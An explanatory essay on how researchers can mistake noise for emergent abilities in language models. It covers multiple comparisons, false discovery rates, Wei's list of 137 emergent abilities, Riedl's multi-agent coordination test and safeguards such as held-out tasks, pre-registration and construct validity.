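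Suppose a researcher plots 100 curves, each for one task and one metric, and noise has a 1% chance of producing a jump in each. The chance of at least one spurious jump is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Small tests can easily have a 1% chance of such an error. On 20 questions with four options each, a model that only guesses has a 1.4% chance of getting at least half right. If the smaller models scored close to 25%, the chart would look like emergence.

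The calculation treats the curves as independent, but curves for the same few models tend to move together. Suppose the 100 tasks form ten groups of ten, and the tasks in each group always jump together. The average number of spurious jumps is still one, and the chance of seeing any falls to about 10%. But when one occurs, ten tasks jump at once, which would look more convincing than a single jump.

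Researchers can also search within a single task. Three definitions of planning, four prompts and five cut-offs for success give 60 possible analyses. If the analyses are independent, there is a 45% chance that at least one shows a spurious jump. The researcher may have a sensible reason for each choice and may not think of this as a search.

The chance that a reported jump is real also depends on how many curves have real jumps. If 5 of the 100 curves have real jumps and the researcher detects them all, about one of the six reported jumps will be false. If only one curve has a real jump and the researcher detects it, about half of the reported jumps will be false. The false discovery rate is the average share of reported findings that are false.

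A researcher who checks 100 curves for sudden jumps can reduce the risk of finding a spurious one by using a stricter standard. With an error rate of 0.05% per curve, the chance of finding any spurious jump is about 5%, but the researcher will also miss more of the weaker real ones.

### Wei's 137 abilities

Jason Wei opens his list, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, by asking whether emergence is rare or common. Answering this requires knowing how many tasks were examined and how many showed emergence, but the list gives only the number that showed it. It contains 67 BIG-Bench tasks, 51 subjects from MMLU, 7 abilities from individual papers and 12 prompting strategies. Wei invites readers to send him emergent abilities he has missed, but does not ask for tasks on which models improved smoothly.

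The missing totals are known for the two largest sources. BIG-Bench has just over 200 tasks and MMLU has 57 subjects, so the list includes about a third of BIG-Bench and nearly 90% of MMLU.

The MMLU subjects are probably not 51 separate discoveries. Wei assigns 44 of them to the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, and the only smaller Chinchilla on the list has 7 billion parameters. All the subjects use the same multiple-choice format. If the larger model had simply become better at answering in that format, as Zhao and colleagues suggest for MMLU in general, scores could have risen in all 44 at once.

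The list is good evidence that on many published tests, small models score near chance and large ones score well above it. It can't show how often this happens or how many different causes there are. No entry is called planning, and the closest is probably "goal step wikihow", a BIG-Bench task about the steps people take to reach everyday goals.

### Abilities that a search misses

Researchers can also make the opposite error and miss an ability because nobody has tried the right prompt or tools. Adding "Let's think step-by-step" to maths word problems, one of the strategies on Wei's list, helped the largest GPT-3 model solve them. Tools can matter as much. For example, models that could not write out the moves for a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle wrote a program that printed them.

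Evaluators can also miss an ability by giving a model too few attempts. Bean and colleagues cite an evaluation by Phuong and colleagues in which the highest scores came from answers the models were unlikely to give, so the models could solve the tasks but rarely would. If a model solves a task in 2% of attempts, 100 attempts have an 87% chance of revealing the ability. Repeated attempts help only if guessing is unlikely to succeed. A model that knows nothing will almost certainly answer a four-option question correctly at least once in 100 attempts.

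Unequal effort on prompts can produce a jump in scores between model sizes. Suppose that small, medium and large models would score 20%, 30% and 40% with the best prompt for each, but 2%, 3% and 5% with a standard prompt. If researchers improve the prompt only for the large model, they will report scores of 2%, 3% and 40%. Using the same prompt for every model does not fully solve this, because some prompts help only large models. According to Wei's list, for example, chain-of-thought prompting began to work for LaMDA at 68 billion parameters. It would be fairer to spend the same effort on finding a good prompt for each size.

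Trying more prompts makes researchers less likely to miss an ability but more likely to be misled by a lucky result. They can reduce the risk of being misled by choosing the prompt on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another.

### Testing for coordination without specifying the roles

Researchers can run Riedl's main test without saying in advance which agent will do what. Ten agents each guess a number from 0 to 50, and their guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents don't communicate or know how many of them there are, and they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 127, the total is too low when they all guess 12 (120) and too high when they all guess 13 (130). They can reach 127 only if some guess differently from others, for example three guessing 12 and seven guessing 13.

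Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, 200 in each of three conditions. In the first condition, agents received only the rules and the advice to use binary search. In the second, each agent also had a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer. In the third, agents had personas and were told to consider what the others might guess and to complement them. The share of groups that found the target did not differ significantly between conditions.

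To look for coordination, Riedl measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose two agents guess high or low at random, and the next total is too high exactly when their guesses differ. Either guess alone tells an observer nothing about the next total, but the two together determine it. Information that only the combination provides is called synergy. One of Riedl's measures is:

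S = I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(X₁₀ now; V next)]

Here V is the group's error, X₁ to X₁₀ are the agents' guesses relative to an equal share of the target, and I is mutual information. A positive S means the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the agents' guesses do when the information from each is added up. If all ten guesses carry the same information, the formula subtracts it ten times, so the measure can miss coordination.

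Small samples tend to inflate such measures, so Riedl compared the results with those expected without coordination. One comparison shuffled the guesses among agents within each round, which breaks up lasting roles. Another rearranged the rounds in short blocks, which disrupts how agents respond to each other over time. A third used simulated agents that followed binary search and ignored one another.

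About 3.5% of the groups passed the test based on S at the 5% level, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, but the combined result for all the groups was highly significant. This can happen if many groups show a small effect in the same direction, but the test then can't identify which groups coordinated. On a second test, for synergy in pairs of agents, about 32% of groups passed individually.

The strictest version of the pair test compared the groups with the simulated agents and divided guesses into three levels instead of two. Only one condition passed, the one with the instruction to consider others (p = 0.025). With three conditions, there is about a 7% chance that at least one would have a p-value this low by luck. The same condition failed an easier version of the test (p = 0.991), and Riedl attributes this failure to sparse data.

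The instruction had a much clearer effect on another measure, how well three agents' guesses together predict the group's next error. This was clearly above its baseline only with the instruction, not in the other two conditions. But three agents' guesses predicted the error hardly better than those of the best two, so the agents may mostly have been aligning with one another rather than taking on complex complementary roles.

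Riedl also tested two sizes of Llama 3.1. With the instruction, groups of the 8-billion-parameter model solved 5.5% of games and groups of the 70-billion-parameter model solved 61%. This could be an ability that emerges with scale, but two sizes can't show how suddenly it appears. Riedl's title uses "emergence" in its older sense from physics and philosophy.

The test doesn't specify the agents' roles in advance, but Riedl still had to choose the group measure, the number of levels and the delay between rounds. A positive result also doesn't show what the agents are doing, so a researcher has to examine their guesses to describe the coordination.

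### Having a model propose the tests

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) uses one model to invent tests for another. The first model, called the scientist, sees a sample of earlier tasks and writes a new one with instructions and a scoring method. It discards any task that is too similar to existing ones. The second model, called the subject, attempts each remaining task several times. The system records a capability if the subject consistently succeeds and a failure if it consistently fails.

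With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about $0.10 each. In one task, GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues. In another, it had to reverse a sentence, capitalise its words and replace "dog" with "cat", but it left out the replacement. About 20% of proposals were still new at the end, so the search had not found everything GPT-4o could do.

Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scorer's agreement with human judgements had an F1 score of 0.86, and the scorer wrongly accepted answers more often than it wrongly rejected them. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the scorer accepts, so it is not a false-positive rate. For example, a scorer with rates of 82% and 90% would have an F1 of 0.86, and 18% of the answers it accepted would be wrong. Agreement was lower on very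 difficult tasks, where a surprising new ability would be most likely to appear.

One of the successes that Lu and colleagues highlight is doubtful. The task asks for the shape of an object from three views, but two of the views conflict. The front view shows a square with sides of 4 units under a triangle 3 units high, for a total height of 7 units, while the side view gives a total height of 5. GPT-4o described a square pyramid and didn't point out the conflict. Because the scientist's question was faulty, the answer is poor evidence of spatial reasoning.

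*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) treats false discoveries as a central problem. It describes discovery as a statistical test in which the researcher has a limited number of queries to reject a family of null hypotheses, each stating that the model lacks some behaviour. One such hypothesis is that the model, when asked to summarise a famous novel, writes more than 100 words at most 20% of the time.

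Suppose the model exceeds 100 words in 18 of 50 summaries. If its true rate were 20%, a result at least this high would occur about 0.6% of the time. That is good evidence for one hypothesis chosen in advance. But if a program tested 1,000 such hypotheses and the true rate were exactly 20% in every case, it would get about six results at least this strong by chance. Controlling the false discovery rate means setting a standard of evidence that takes all the tested hypotheses into account.

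The same method could test a habit in the booking agent. The null hypothesis might be that the agent checks baggage rules on at most 10% of trips without luggage. Rejecting it would establish that the agent makes this unnecessary check on more than 10% of these trips, but not why. The method also can't discover a behaviour that no person or model has included in the family of hypotheses.

### Safeguards

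Each safeguard rules out a different explanation for a finding, so one can't replace another. A random-feature baseline tests whether any disturbance to the model would have the same effect. When Hanna and Ameisen set randomly chosen features to zero, performance sometimes fell, so a fall after removing a "planning" feature is weak evidence by itself. Strengthening random features did not improve performance, so the improvement from strengthening planning features is stronger evidence. Riedl shuffled guesses for a similar purpose.

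Held-out tasks, which researchers set aside until the end, guard against memorised answers and against prompts or cut-offs that happen to suit the original tasks. Bean and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. Models did noticeably worse on similar new questions that other researchers wrote. If one of 100 curves has a spurious jump because of lucky guesses, the jump will probably disappear on new questions. But if the jump comes from an unusually good training run, the same model will probably do well on the new questions too. To rule this out, researchers have to train the model again with different random seeds.

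When researchers report all the curves they plotted, readers can see whether a jump is one result out of three or one out of 300. The report should include the prompts and metrics they abandoned. Full reporting lets others estimate how many false findings to expect, though it doesn't prevent them.

Pre-registration prevents researchers from choosing the hypothesis or the standard for success after they see the results. Howe's forecasts of when induction would appear are the clearest example among the studies of emergence. A registered test can still measure the wrong thing. For example, a researcher could correctly predict a jump in scores on a "planning" benchmark that mainly tests whether models follow the required format.

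The remaining safeguard is construct validity, evidence that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) criticises AI researchers for mostly reporting benchmark results as if they were capabilities. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 78.2% of benchmarks defined what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence that their test was valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures depend partly on the reviewers' judgement. When two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

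Bean and colleagues recommend separately testing the other skills that a task requires. About a fifth of the benchmarks in their review required answers in a structured format such as JSON, which can itself be difficult for a model. For a planning test, researchers could first check whether the model can write a valid tool call when told which tool to use, and allow another attempt if only the format is wrong. They could also check whether the test's scores agree more closely with those from other planning tests than with those from tests of formatting or arithmetic, as they should if the test measures planning. Only 35.2% of the articles in the review compared their benchmark with others that measured something similar.
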